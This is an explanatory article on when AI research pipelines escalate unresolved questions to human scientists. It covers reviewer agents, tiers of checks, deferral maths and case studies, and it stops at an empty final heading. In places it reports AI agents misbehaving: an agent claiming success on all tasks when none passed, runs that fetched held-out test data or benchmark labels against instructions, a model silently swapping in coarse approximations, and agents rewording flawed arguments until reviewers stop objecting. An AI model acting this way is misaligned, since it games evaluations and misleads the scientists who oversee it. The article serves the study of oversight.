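# Escalation from AI systems to human scientists: which unresolved questions need expert review

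## What escalation means in an AI research pipeline

In AI-assisted science, escalation means that an AI system passes a particular question to a human expert because the question meets a stated condition. The system is usually a *research pipeline*, a chain of AI agents that carries out several stages of research, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses and writing up results. An agent is a language model that can also run software and query databases.

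Pipelines of this kind produce results faster than scientists can check them. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, identify human checking as the bottleneck. They argue that researchers ought to read everything critically, but that this is hardly feasible in the time they have, and that the logs of a complex agent are too long for human review. Pipelines therefore need a way to select which results a person looks at, and an escalation rule is one option.

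### A disputed gene

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline searches a biobank, a store of DNA and health records from several hundred thousand volunteers, for genes that a drug might target. It finds that people who carry a certain variant have higher rates of coronary heart disease. Several genes lie close to the variant. The analysis agent picks gene A because that gene is more active in the livers of carriers, and it writes that gene A raises the risk of heart disease.

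Two *reviewer agents* (AI agents that criticise or check another agent's work) then go over the analysis. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes a real pipeline with such a pair. Its Critic agent looks for statistical artefacts, data leakage and confounding, and its Defender agent assesses whether the evidence supports keeping the candidate. In the gene case, the Critic objects that the analysis may have counted some patients twice. It also objects that the variant raises the activity of the neighbouring gene B, so the variant may affect the heart through B. The Defender answers that the code removes duplicates and that the signal for gene A is stronger than the signal for gene B.

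The pipeline can deal with the duplicates by itself. It reruns the code, counts the patient identifiers and finds none repeated, so no scientist needs to hear about it. The question about Gene B is harder to settle because a separate database of gene activity links the variant to both genes, and a statistical test for whether two genetic signals share a cause is positive for both. The remaining option is a laboratory experiment that switches off each gene in liver cells, which this pipeline can't run because it has no laboratory. Its operators had written a rule to ask a geneticist when reviewers still dispute a causal gene after the data checks run out, so the pipeline sends the question to one.

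*Paper2Agent* (2025) describes a system that turns published papers into working agents, and one agent's conclusion differed from that of its source paper. The agent, built from the paper on the genomics model AlphaGenome, examined a variant associated with LDL cholesterol and named *SORT1* as the most likely causal gene, whereas the original paper had stressed *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. The agent relied partly on a predicted effect on *SORT1* activity in the liver, with a quantile score of 0.99982. The researchers then checked measured gene activity in human liver tissue and found a very strong link between the variant and *SORT1* (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁵). They still considered the question open, because a variant in such a region can affect several neighbouring genes at once. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) points out that a real biobank offers no verifiable reward for this kind of claim, so an agent's choice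 of causal gene needs experimental validation.

A pipeline with no escalation rule has to settle such disputes internally, and may do so badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and six days for each. The agents could send drafts to several automated reviewing tools. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the agents' own review were far harsher. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The researchers who wrote the two original papers later rejected both submissions.

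### What escalation is not

A *fixed checkpoint* is a point where a human must approve the work regardless of what the system reports about it, such as a rule that a geneticist must sign off on every gene claim before publication. Under that rule, the geneticist would have seen gene A even if the Critic had found nothing to object to. Many pipelines combine fixed checkpoints with escalation. On the publishing platform in *Traxia* (2026), for example, conflicting conclusions go to a human arbiter, and every proposal by an autonomous agent waits for approval whether or not there is a conflict.

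In an *audit*, a person or another agent reviews saved records after the pipeline has moved on. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for example, audit agents trace claims and reproduce analyses from stored checkpoints. An audit can find that gene A was a mistake, but unless it happens between research rounds, it cannot stop the next agent from building on that mistake first.

A clarifying question concerns the task, such as "Should the analysis include patients under 40?" Whoever commissioned the work can answer it without knowing liver genetics. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, gives such questions their own event type, the "whisper". A whisper is narrow, has a deadline and a set of permitted answers, and falls back on a default if nobody replies. A default is tolerable for an age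 limit, but not for the choice between gene A and gene B, because it would just be the pipeline's guess.

*Abstention* means that the system gives no answer and asks nobody. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as the refusal to answer a query. The pipeline would have abstained if it had written "causal gene unclear" and gone on to the next variant. A handoff also needs a recipient. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes learning to defer, the research field behind many escalation rules, as abstention plus routing the rejected case to an external expert. The "expert" in that paper is a stronger AI model. Passing gene A to a stronger model may well improve the answer, but no scientist sees the question.

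Terms are used loosely enough to make results hard to compare. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark, counts a request for clarification as a proper abstention. Shahid and colleagues want the record to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer, so that a geneticist reading the log a month later can tell whether the pipeline found the gene undecidable or ran out of time.

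### When a question is unresolved

An *external check* is a test that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as formal proof verification, a rerun of code or a laboratory measurement. A question is *unresolved* if it is still open after the pipeline has run every available external check.

By this definition, the reviewers' dispute about duplicate patients was a disagreement but not an unresolved question, because a rerun settled it. Disagreement and low confidence are signs that a question may be open, but a pipeline that escalates on those signs alone will send scientists a lot of work that a script could have done. Agreement doesn't settle a question either. If the Critic and the Defender had both accepted gene A, the data still wouldn't have distinguished A from B any better. Two reviewers built on the same model are also prone to *correlated errors*, mistakes that several systems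 make on the same cases, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Whether a question is unresolved depends partly on which checks are available, and so on the pipeline's budget. With a robotic laboratory and a year, the pipeline might be able to settle the dispute about gene B without expert opinion. The geneticist therefore needs to know which checks the pipeline ran and which it left out because of cost. Her most useful answer may be that the experiment is worth paying for.

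### The ladder of checks

External checks differ widely in what they prove. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sort these checks, along with the weaker signals that pipelines use in their place, into eight tiers in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. They order the tiers by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

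| Tier | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask |
| II | Executable test, or prediction of held-out data | Untested cases; a correct number from a wrong mechanism |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Why the result occurred, and anything the instruments miss |
| IV | Grounding in cited sources | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
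| V | Learned score that stands in for the truth | Whether the system has learned to satisfy the scorer |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | Whether the expert was misled |
| VII | Agreement among agents; system logs | Whether the agents share a mistake |
| VIII | The model's own opinion | Nearly everything |

Tiers I to III can remove the need for a human, but only for the exact claim they test. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how confidently it is worded. A unit test establishes what a program does on the tested input, and a measurement establishes how the measured sample behaved.

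Tiers IV and V rank above the human expert but do not make the expert unnecessary. A conclusion can be false even when its citations are correct, and a learned score comes from a model that another model can learn to exploit. Ding and colleagues place both tiers above expert judgement because they rank checks by independence from the system under test, and a persuasive agent can win over a human expert. The ranking is based on an argument about how checks can be gamed rather than on measured error rates, and a careful geneticist may well catch mistakes in the gene A analysis that a citation checker would pass.

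A system's own report is at the bottom of the ladder and can be worthless. The survey cites an audit of a research agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Predictions from specialised scientific models also belong low on the ladder, even when they are precise numbers. The 0.99982 for *SORT1* was a model's estimate, whereas the tissue data the researchers looked up were measurements.

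A single result usually spans several tiers, so the ladder has to be applied claim by claim. In the gene case:

- That no patient appears twice is a tier II matter, and it is settled.
- That the link between variant and disease recurs in data the agent never saw would be tier II as well.
- That switching off gene A changes how liver cells handle cholesterol would be tier III, if somebody ran the experiment. It would still not show that the same thing causes heart disease in people.
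- That gene A and not gene B is responsible has, for now, only the arguments of two reviewer agents behind it.

Ding and colleagues see a recurring failure here, in which the best-checked part of a result makes the accompanying interpretation seem more credible than it should. For example, a report that opens with "all code reproduces" makes the claim about gene A sound more certain than it is.

Even in the strong tiers, people still have to choose the criterion. Lotz and Wenzel note that in software, oversight moves from reading lines of code to asking whether a test the agent wrote for itself tests the right thing. They compare this with a laboratory analyser, which staff validate once against reference standards and then trust. That works because the analyser's task never changes, whereas a research agent gets a new task with every call.

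### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Suppose that a reviewer agent has judged 200 gene claims, and that later experiments revealed which were right. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Claim is right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

The *miss rate* is the share of wrong results that a reviewer approves, here 10 of 40, or 25 per cent. A *false alarm* is an objection to a correct result, and the rate here is 16 of 160, or 10 per cent. The miss rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved results that are wrong, which is 10 of 154, or about 6.5 per cent. That figure sounds reassuring even though the reviewer approved a quarter of the wrong results.

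*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. If the reviewer attached 99 per cent confidence to each approval, it was overconfident, because 144 of 154, or 93.5 per cent, were right. A system can also look well calibrated on average while being badly calibrated on particular groups of cases. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy on everyday decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80 per cent against an actual 78. On particular groups of cases, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, and these errors cancelled out. The decisions were not research claims, so the figures may not carry over to genetics, but errors can cancel out in an average there too.

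Neither error rate means much without the other, since a reviewer that objects to everything has a miss rate of zero. Kirgis and colleagues ran into this problem. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, and the human experts agreed. But both papers under review were poor, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected good work too.

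The two errors also affect different people. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026), which tests a search for published experiments on genetic variants, a false positive mainly gives a human reviewer more to read, while a false negative may hide an experiment that matters to a patient. A *deferral rule* takes these consequences into account and sends a case to an expert when the expected benefit outweighs the expert's time.

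With real data, the top left cell of the table is the hardest to fill, because nobody looks for errors among approved claims unless something prompts them to. One way to prompt that search is an *audit sample*, a set of results drawn at random for expert review regardless of the system's confidence. Another is a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it.

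### Two opposite failures

An AI research pipeline can escalate too little or too much. The 10 wrong claims that the reviewer agent approved never reach a scientist, and later work builds on them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe this as errors propagating at scale, and note that escalating everything to prevent it saves no human labour.

The other failure happens after the handoff. Suppose no external check can settle any of the 46 objections, so all of them go to the geneticist, who is busy and approves every disputed claim. This is *rubber-stamping*, approval that does not depend on whether the result is right. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. All 40 wrong claims go out, as they would have without any review, but 30 of them now carry a geneticist's signature. If the log records only "approved", a reader cannot tell this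 from an honest review.

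## How existing research systems hand work to scientists

A handoff can start in three ways: the workflow reaches a point where it always stops for a person, the system detects a condition such as a stalled review, or the scientist steps in unprompted. A geneticist might review a claim about gene A because every gene claim goes to her, because two reviewer agents still disagreed after the data checks, or because she opened the report herself and doubted the claim. Strictly, only the second way counts as escalation. Some systems don't involve the scientist until the run is over.

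### Before and after the run

In the simplest design, a person sets the task and receives the results but takes no part in the work in between. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, also called Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset, and Kosmos works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to a shared store of findings, and uses that store to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis.

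The scientist cannot intervene between cycles. The developers list this as a limitation, along with the system's sensitivity to the wording of the objective. A poorly phrased objective can therefore waste a whole run before anyone notices.

All the checking happens at the end of a Kosmos run, and there is a lot to check. Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to test each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The experts supported 79.4 per cent of the statements overall, including 85.5 per cent of those based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent of those based on literature, but only 57.9 per cent of those that combined the two into an interpretation. Interpretations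 are also the hardest statements to check by machine, because there is no code to rerun.

Experts could at first answer "unsure". The developers then reviewed those answers, clarified the statements where necessary and asked for a definite verdict. The accuracy figures therefore have no category for unresolved questions.

In one run, Kosmos closed such a question by itself. It analysed metabolites from the brains of mice in which cooling had protected against brain injury. Like the scientists who had collected the data, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out the alternative, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not support this step, because the measurements covered only the levels of the molecules and not how fast cells were producing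 them. A biochemist might have spotted the problem quickly if Kosmos had paused for expert review.

People sometimes help shape the final report as well as read it. For a Kosmos run on proteins in neurons affected by tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, the researchers compared the reports the system wrote after 8 and 35 cycles. They found the 8-cycle report more coherent, wrote new titles and summaries for its discoveries, and had Kosmos generate a final report from those.

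### Between rounds

*DiscoveryAgent* describes a system that adds a fixed checkpoint between rounds of research. Each round is an inner loop in which a director agent tests a single hypothesis by sending queries to agents that write code or search the literature. The director reads each answer before choosing the next query, and a reviewer agent criticises the work at set intervals. The round ends when the director has used all its allotted queries or considers the hypothesis sufficiently explored. In the outer loop, the system merges the round's report into a running memory of findings and returns control to the scientist.

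The scientist then sees several candidate hypotheses, each with a justification and a test plan. She can accept one, edit it, send it back with comments or write her own. She can also attach general instructions, such as a ban on causal language. Before deciding, she can question an audit agent about the saved records. The next director receives her chosen hypothesis with instructions to test it and avoid unrelated analyses.

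The scientist's main task at this checkpoint is to choose what to investigate next. The interface doesn't require her to say whether the last round was right, although she can hardly choose without forming a view of it.

Three case studies show how experts used it:

- An astronomer steered 16 rounds of work on estimating the distances of galaxies from their brightness and images. In the early rounds she or he had to keep restating the goal, which wavered between picking out nearby galaxies and predicting exact distances. Later the astronomer's main task was to choose follow-up hypotheses and judge when the search had converged.
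- An economist studied the cost of home insurance in Florida. The system kept drifting from description towards causal claims, and the economist corrected it between rounds.
- A computational biologist looked for genes linked to autoimmune disease, and compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student. The system ran well-defined analyses competently, but its initial hypotheses often needed heavy editing before they asked anything biologically meaningful.

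A rule that called in an expert only when the system reported a problem might never have brought in the economist. The language models behind the agent tended to use causal analysis by default, so the system detected no problem.

The checkpoint also let mistakes through. In the biologist's project, the agent had to identify paralogs, genes that arose by duplication from a common ancestor. It grouped genes by the first letters of their symbols, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. This error undermined the conclusion of round 3 and was found only in a later audit. A scientist who picks the next hypothesis from a summary of findings can easily miss how the agent defined its terms.

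#### Steered and autonomous runs

The same system can run without a scientist, adopting the hypotheses it proposes. *DiscoveryAgent* compares the two modes on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory assays that measure how mutations alter a protein's function. The task was to build a model that predicts these measurements. In one run, a machine-learning scientist with experience in protein modelling steered the system towards learning the effects of mutations directly from assay data. The autonomous run instead blended scores from existing pretrained models.

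The researchers scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations matched the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median score across the 217 assays was 0.551 for the steered model and 0.531 for the autonomous model. The steered model did better on 134 of the assays, a difference that chance variation between assays is unlikely to explain (p = 6.2 × 10⁻⁴). The two models ranked second and third among 113 methods, most of them published predictors.

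This is weak evidence for steering, even though the p-value is small. The test compares two finished models, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with another scientist or a second autonomous run. The researchers caution that they can't credit the advantage to steering alone, because the underlying models and research budgets also differed. The autonomous run had also downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to, so the researchers rolled it back to the end of round 5 and resumed from there. They excluded Kosmos from the comparison because its run had fetched the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

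In a second task, the system learned without human steering to sort variable stars into seven classes. Its balanced accuracy was 86.23 per cent, compared with 83.56 per cent for a model built on features that experts had designed. Both tasks have a numerical score that determines which model is better, so neither tests the checkpoint on questions that no external check can settle.

### When a review stalls

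Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a workspace in which a mathematician directs a team of agents, and it contacts the mathematician when certain things go wrong. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents. The user talks to a project coordinator agent, which hands each goal to one or more workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which calls on specialised agents for literature searches, coding and proofs. All the agents share a file system and exchange messages. The developers found that the agents, like people in an organisation, needed clear routes for passing problems upwards.

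The system also requires the user to approve a research question and goals before work begins. The project coordinator drafts these after discussing the problem with the user.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the rest with a variant of the moving sofa problem. The original problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. In the variant, the shape has to get round corners to the left and to the right, and the mathematician wants to prove an upper limit on its area by means of a large computer search. A stalled search reaches the mathematician in the following steps:

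1. A coding agent writes the search program. It cannot mark the code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the expected values in the tests.
2. The number of cases explodes and the program fails. The reviewer agent keeps rejecting it, which blocks the workstream coordinator.
3. The system keeps the failed attempt in the shared files instead of silently starting again, and the project coordinator reads it.
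4. The project coordinator tells the user in the chat that the search is too inefficient and that the literature has few other examples. It asks whether the user has an intuition for a better way to prune the search, and points to a document with the details.
5. The user suggests a pruning rule based on topology and asks for extra workstreams to look into other bounds. The other agents carry on in the meantime.

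The mathematician gets a question about pruning strategy, which draws on mathematical insight, and doesn't have to debug the code. The walkthrough is a representative session with some hypothetical turns, so it explains the design but doesn't measure how well the design works.

#### Reports, margin notes and warnings

Every workstream has to produce a written report. Several reviewer agents check the report's logic, citations and code outputs, and the same reviewers return each round until all of them approve. If the workstream coordinator cannot satisfy them, it can escalate to the project coordinator. The system then marks the workstream as unfinished and warns the user that the report may contain unresolved issues.

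When the reviewers get stuck on part of an argument, the system highlights that part of the report and adds a note in the margin. Other margin notes record where a claim came from, such as a pruning rule the user suggested or a bound taken from a particular paper. These notes can be useful even when they require no response. G. Bérczi, a mathematician who used the system on conjectures about Stirling coefficients, noticed a key insight through a margin comment and then asked about it in the chat.

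When a workstream fails outright, the user sees a prominent warning next to the interim reports, which remain available. The developers keep failed attempts because knowing what doesn't work helps the user and the agents plan the next attempt.

#### What sets off the alarm

Zheng and colleagues are less clear about when the system escalates a stalled review. They write that a coordinator "can" escalate if it is unable to pass the review, which leaves the timing to a language model. They also say that current models are far worse than people at judging what to do when an unexpected problem comes up.

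The system can alert scientists too late. Agents sometimes get caught in an endless cycle of revision and rejection, which users call a "death spiral", and their reasoning becomes more and more hallucinated as it goes on. The developers have added measures against this but have not eliminated it. Early users have learned to recognise the pattern and trust the output less. When users spot it, they are detecting a stalled review that the system should have reported.

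A flawed argument may also never reach the mathematician. An agent that cannot repair the argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw, and the review then ends in approval. In the gene example, the analysis agent would reword its case for gene A until the Critic stopped objecting. Zheng and colleagues describe this as relatively rare but give no rate. They add that such arguments are hard for people to untangle too, so the errors that escape the reviewers may well be worse than average.

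The evidence that the handoffs help comes from case studies. A small number of mathematicians have used the system, and the published cases are successes, but other users found it less effective. The benchmark results don't show whether the handoffs help, because the developers had to switch them off to run the tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the system received only the question and had to return a single answer. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on. No mathematicians helped it during the test, so the gain may come from the extra agents, tools, review rounds and computing time.

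### When the scientist steps in

Users of the AI co-mathematician can also message the project coordinator at any time. The project coordinator passes the request to the relevant workstream, whose coordinator works it into the report before submitting the report for review. The user can inspect any agent's detailed activity, but by default sees only what the project coordinator passes on. This saves reading time, but it also means that a scientist's chance of noticing a problem depends partly on what the project coordinator includes.

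One striking published case began with a failed proof. M. Lackenby gave the system an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. A finite group can be described by a list of generators and the relations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has such a description in which dropping any one relation makes the group infinite. The system set up one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it.

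The first result was a proof that the system had marked as incorrect after a reviewer agent found a flaw in it. Lackenby read it anyway. He thought the strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof. Lackenby then generalised the result, added examples and asked for a final review, which found two minor issues.

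The result depended on both the agents and the mathematician. The workstream had been looking for counterexamples and had settled for a sharper conjecture. While criticising the workstream's report, a reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the statement instead. The system correctly warned Lackenby that the proof had a gap, but it took an expert to see that the gap could be filled. Someone who used such warnings only to decide what to discard would have lost the result. Lackenby thinks the system works best when the user knows the area.

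Scientists also step in when a system has raised no doubt. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, discusses two published examples. In one, a complexity theorist writing up a theorem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro pointed out relevant earlier work that the draft had missed and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. In the other, an expert was using OpenAI's GPT-5 to model how a thermonuclear burn spreads through fuel. GPT-5 replaced full numerical solutions with coarse approximations without saying so, and the expert rejected the approximations. An escalation rule would have caught this substitution only if its designers had thought to check for it.

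Some systems are built around such interventions. FreePhDLabor, for example, lets a scientist interrupt a run and write corrections into the agents' lasting memory. But Emami and colleagues note that interrupting a coding agent mid-run works only if a person monitors it continuously or the agent knows when to ask for help. Agents can't yet be relied on to ask. In the same paper's small experiment, a GPT-5-mini agent that could ask a user questions did so once in ten tasks.

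### How common each design is

Emami and colleagues sorted 19 systems by the main channel through which people give them feedback.

| Main channel for feedback | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On the finished output | 7 | Kosmos, AI Scientist-v2 |
| After a phase, such as forming hypotheses | 4 | Google's Co-Scientist, AgentLaboratory |
| On the research plan, mostly before work starts | 4 | El Agente Q, Organa |
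| At any time during the run | 4 | FreePhDLabor, ScienceClaw |

In the first three rows, which cover 15 of the 19 systems, the workflow largely determines when a person is involved. In the last row, the scientist can choose when to get involved. The systems were chosen to be representative rather than drawn at random, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field. A system can also support more than one channel.

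Ding and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 runnable systems in their survey (88 per cent) disclose at least one point where a human enters, but a system can count towards that figure even if no scientist sees its work between the first prompt and the final report. Supplying a topic, a template or a baseline paper to build on counts as human entry, as does approving individual steps. Of the ten coded systems the survey gives as examples, eight disclose a human entry point. In six of those eight, the person only provides a topic, template or baseline. The two that also have step-by-step approval are ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, and CAMEO, a materials-science platform that predates language-model agents.

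The figure also rests on one person's reading of the papers. A second coder independently checked ten systems for released artefacts, level of autonomy, novelty checks and disclosure of how results were selected, but did not check the human entry points.

Neither survey's coding scheme includes the condition that triggers a handoff. Their counts show where a person can enter, but not how many systems would ever call one in. A run with no request for help is therefore hard to interpret. Perhaps nothing in it needed an expert, or perhaps the system had no rule for asking. The invented rule in the gene example is more explicit than the published description of the co-mathematician's report review. It specifies when to ask and whom, so someone reading the logs could check whether the pipeline followed it.

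## When a handoff is worth a scientist's time

Even a well-written escalation rule can waste an expert's time. If a geneticist spends an hour checking one claim, she can't spend that hour on another, and she may still miss an error in the claim she checks. Whether to ask her depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong claim would do, how often she misses errors and how long the review would take.

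### The basic rule

The rule starts from the *reject option*, which dates to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explain that if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and passing the case on carries a fixed penalty c, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. With c = 0.05, it answers only when it is at least 95 per cent sure. The penalty for passing a case on is the same whoever receives it, so the reject option does not account for how well that person handles the case.

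A research pipeline needs a version that includes the reviewer. Four quantities go into it:

- p, the chance that the result is wrong
- L, the loss from accepting a wrong result, here in hours of wasted work
- m, the reviewer's miss rate
- c, the cost of the review, also in hours

If the pipeline accepts the result without review, the expected loss is p × L. If it escalates, it pays c for certain, and the errors that the reviewer misses still do their damage, so the expected loss is c + p × m × L. Escalation is cheaper when

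p × L × (1 − m) > c

The left side is the loss that the review avoids on average. With a perfect reviewer (m = 0) and L = 1, the inequality reduces to Chow's rule.

Suppose that a wrong gene claim wastes 20 hours of later analysis and that a review takes 1 hour. A careful geneticist who misses 20 per cent of errors (m = 0.2) is worth asking when the probability that the claim is wrong, p, exceeds 1 ÷ (20 × 0.8), or 6.25 per cent. For one who misses 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. At a miss rate of 95 per cent, which is close to automatic approval, it reaches 100 per cent, so reviewing even a claim that is certain to be wrong only breaks even. If the claim about gene A has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, an hour of careful review avoids 4.8 hours of wasted work on average, while an hour of near-automatic approval avoids 0.3 hours, a net loss of 0.7.

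The rule also applies to results that a reviewer agent has already approved. In the invented table of 200 gene claims, about 6.5 per cent of the approved claims were wrong. Each hour a careful geneticist spends checking them avoids 1.04 hours of loss, which barely justifies her time, even though the approved claims include a quarter of all the wrong ones. To make her review more worthwhile, the pipeline has to send her the approved claims that are more likely to be wrong or have more at stake.

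The thresholds depend heavily on L. If a wrong claim wastes 200 hours instead of 20, they fall to a tenth, and a reviewer who misses 95 per cent of errors becomes worth asking at p = 10 per cent. A longer review may well be a better use of time than a careless one. Suppose the geneticist misses 80 per cent of errors in a one-hour review and 20 per cent in a three-hour review. For the claim about gene A, the one-hour review prevents 1.2 hours of expected loss, a net gain of 0.2 hours. The three-hour review prevents 4.8 hours, a net gain of 1.8. Managers who shorten reviews to get through more claims can therefore get less benefit from each expert hour.

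All of this assumes that the pipeline has usable values for p and m. For example, p could come from a confidence score checked against past results, and m from seeded errors.

### When reviewers reject correct results

The basic rule contains a simplification: the reviewer never rejects a correct result. Real reviewers do. Let f be the reviewer's false alarm rate and G the loss from dropping a correct result. Escalation is then worthwhile when

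p × L × (1 − m) > c + (1 − p) × f × G

Throughout the table, L is 20 hours and c is 1 hour. In the last column, the reviewer rejects 10 per cent of correct results, and each such rejection wastes 10 hours.

| Miss rate | Threshold for p, no false alarms | Threshold for p, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 6.25% | 11.8% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

False alarms nearly double the threshold for a careful reviewer. They make no difference in the last row because the result there is certainly wrong, and a false alarm happens only when the reviewer rejects a correct result.

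Once a correct result has a value, G, the pipeline has a third choice, which is to discard the claim without asking anyone. This loses (1 − p) × G on average. With these numbers, discarding a claim loses less on average than accepting it when p exceeds one third. An expert can therefore make her hour worthwhile by stopping a wrong result that the pipeline would have accepted or by rescuing a correct one that it would have discarded, as Lackenby did when he repaired the rejected group-theory proof.

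If the geneticist's miss rate is 0.2, she is worth asking when p is between 11.8 and 61.5 per cent. Below that range it is better to accept the claim without review, and above it to discard the claim without review. If her miss rate is 0.8, one of those two options is better than asking her at every value of p, whereas under the basic rule she was worth asking whenever p was above 25 per cent.

### Learning to defer

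So far, m has been a single number for each reviewer, but a geneticist may be excellent on liver genes and poor on brain genes. The pipeline's own model has strengths and weaknesses too. *Learning to defer*, a framework from Madras and colleagues (2018), accounts for both the reviewer's and the model's. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) explain in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that a system with a reject option usually decides whether to hand off a case from its own confidence, whereas a learning-to-defer system also estimates the human's chance of being right.

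Mozannar and Sontag extended the approach to questions with any number of possible answers. Their system has a *classifier*, which answers the question, and a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They train both on past cases for which they have the correct answer and the expert's answer. The aim is to minimise the *system loss*:

system loss = average of (classifier's cost on cases it keeps + expert's cost on cases it defers)

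If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and asking the expert adds no loss, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. So an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time overall should not get a case on which she has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the classifier has an 80 per cent chance.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for asking. In the gene example, a wrong claim counts as a loss of 1 and an hour of review as a loss of 0.05. Suppose the classifier has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a claim, which is an expected loss of 0.10. Asking a geneticist who has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong gives an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, so the system asks her. Asking a colleague who has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong would give 0.11, so the system would decide the claim itself.

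This is the same comparison as the basic rule. Without false alarms, the chance that a claim is still wrong after review is p × m. Escalation is worthwhile when the drop from p to p × m exceeds c ÷ L, which is the earlier inequality divided by L.

#### The "defer" class

A computer can't easily minimise the system loss directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so there is no sign of which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. In the gene case, the model would have four outputs: "gene A", "gene B", "neither" and "ask the geneticist". Training raises the score of the correct answer on every past case, and raises the score of "ask the geneticist" only on cases the geneticist got right. On a new case, the system chooses the output with the highest score.

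Mozannar and Sontag prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, this training method leads to the same decisions as minimising errors directly. For a limited model, they argue that the classifier and the rejector should be trained together. They illustrate this with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary between answers. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the answers in neither. With joint training, the rejector can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can do well on the smaller one.

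The scores from this method are not reliable probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick converted the deferral score into an estimate of the expert's chance of being right and found that it can exceed 100 per cent, as it did on 39.4 per cent of test cases in an image-recognition simulation. The system can still defer the right cases, but an estimate above 100 per cent can't be used to calculate whether a handoff is worth the expert's time. Verma and Nalisnick instead trained each output as a separate yes-or-no question, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 per cent. The average gap between estimated and actual expert accuracy was then 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the original method with its estimates capped at 100 per cent.

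#### More than one person to ask

A pipeline may have a choice of experts, such as a geneticist, a statistician and a cardiologist. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) add one output to the classifier for each expert. The system keeps a case if the classifier is more likely to be right than any of the experts, and otherwise sends it to the expert most likely to be right. A question about double-counted patients could then go to the statistician even if the geneticist has the better overall record.

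A system can also try checks that use fewer resources before it asks a scientist. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of models, each more accurate than the last but more resource-intensive to run. At each stage, the system either accepts the current answer or runs the next model, and the resources used add up across stages. The last stage in the paper is another model, but the same accounting would work with a scientist there. A pipeline would do a rerun or use a second model only if that had a reasonable chance of making the scientist's review unnecessary or better.

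### When the expert gets tired

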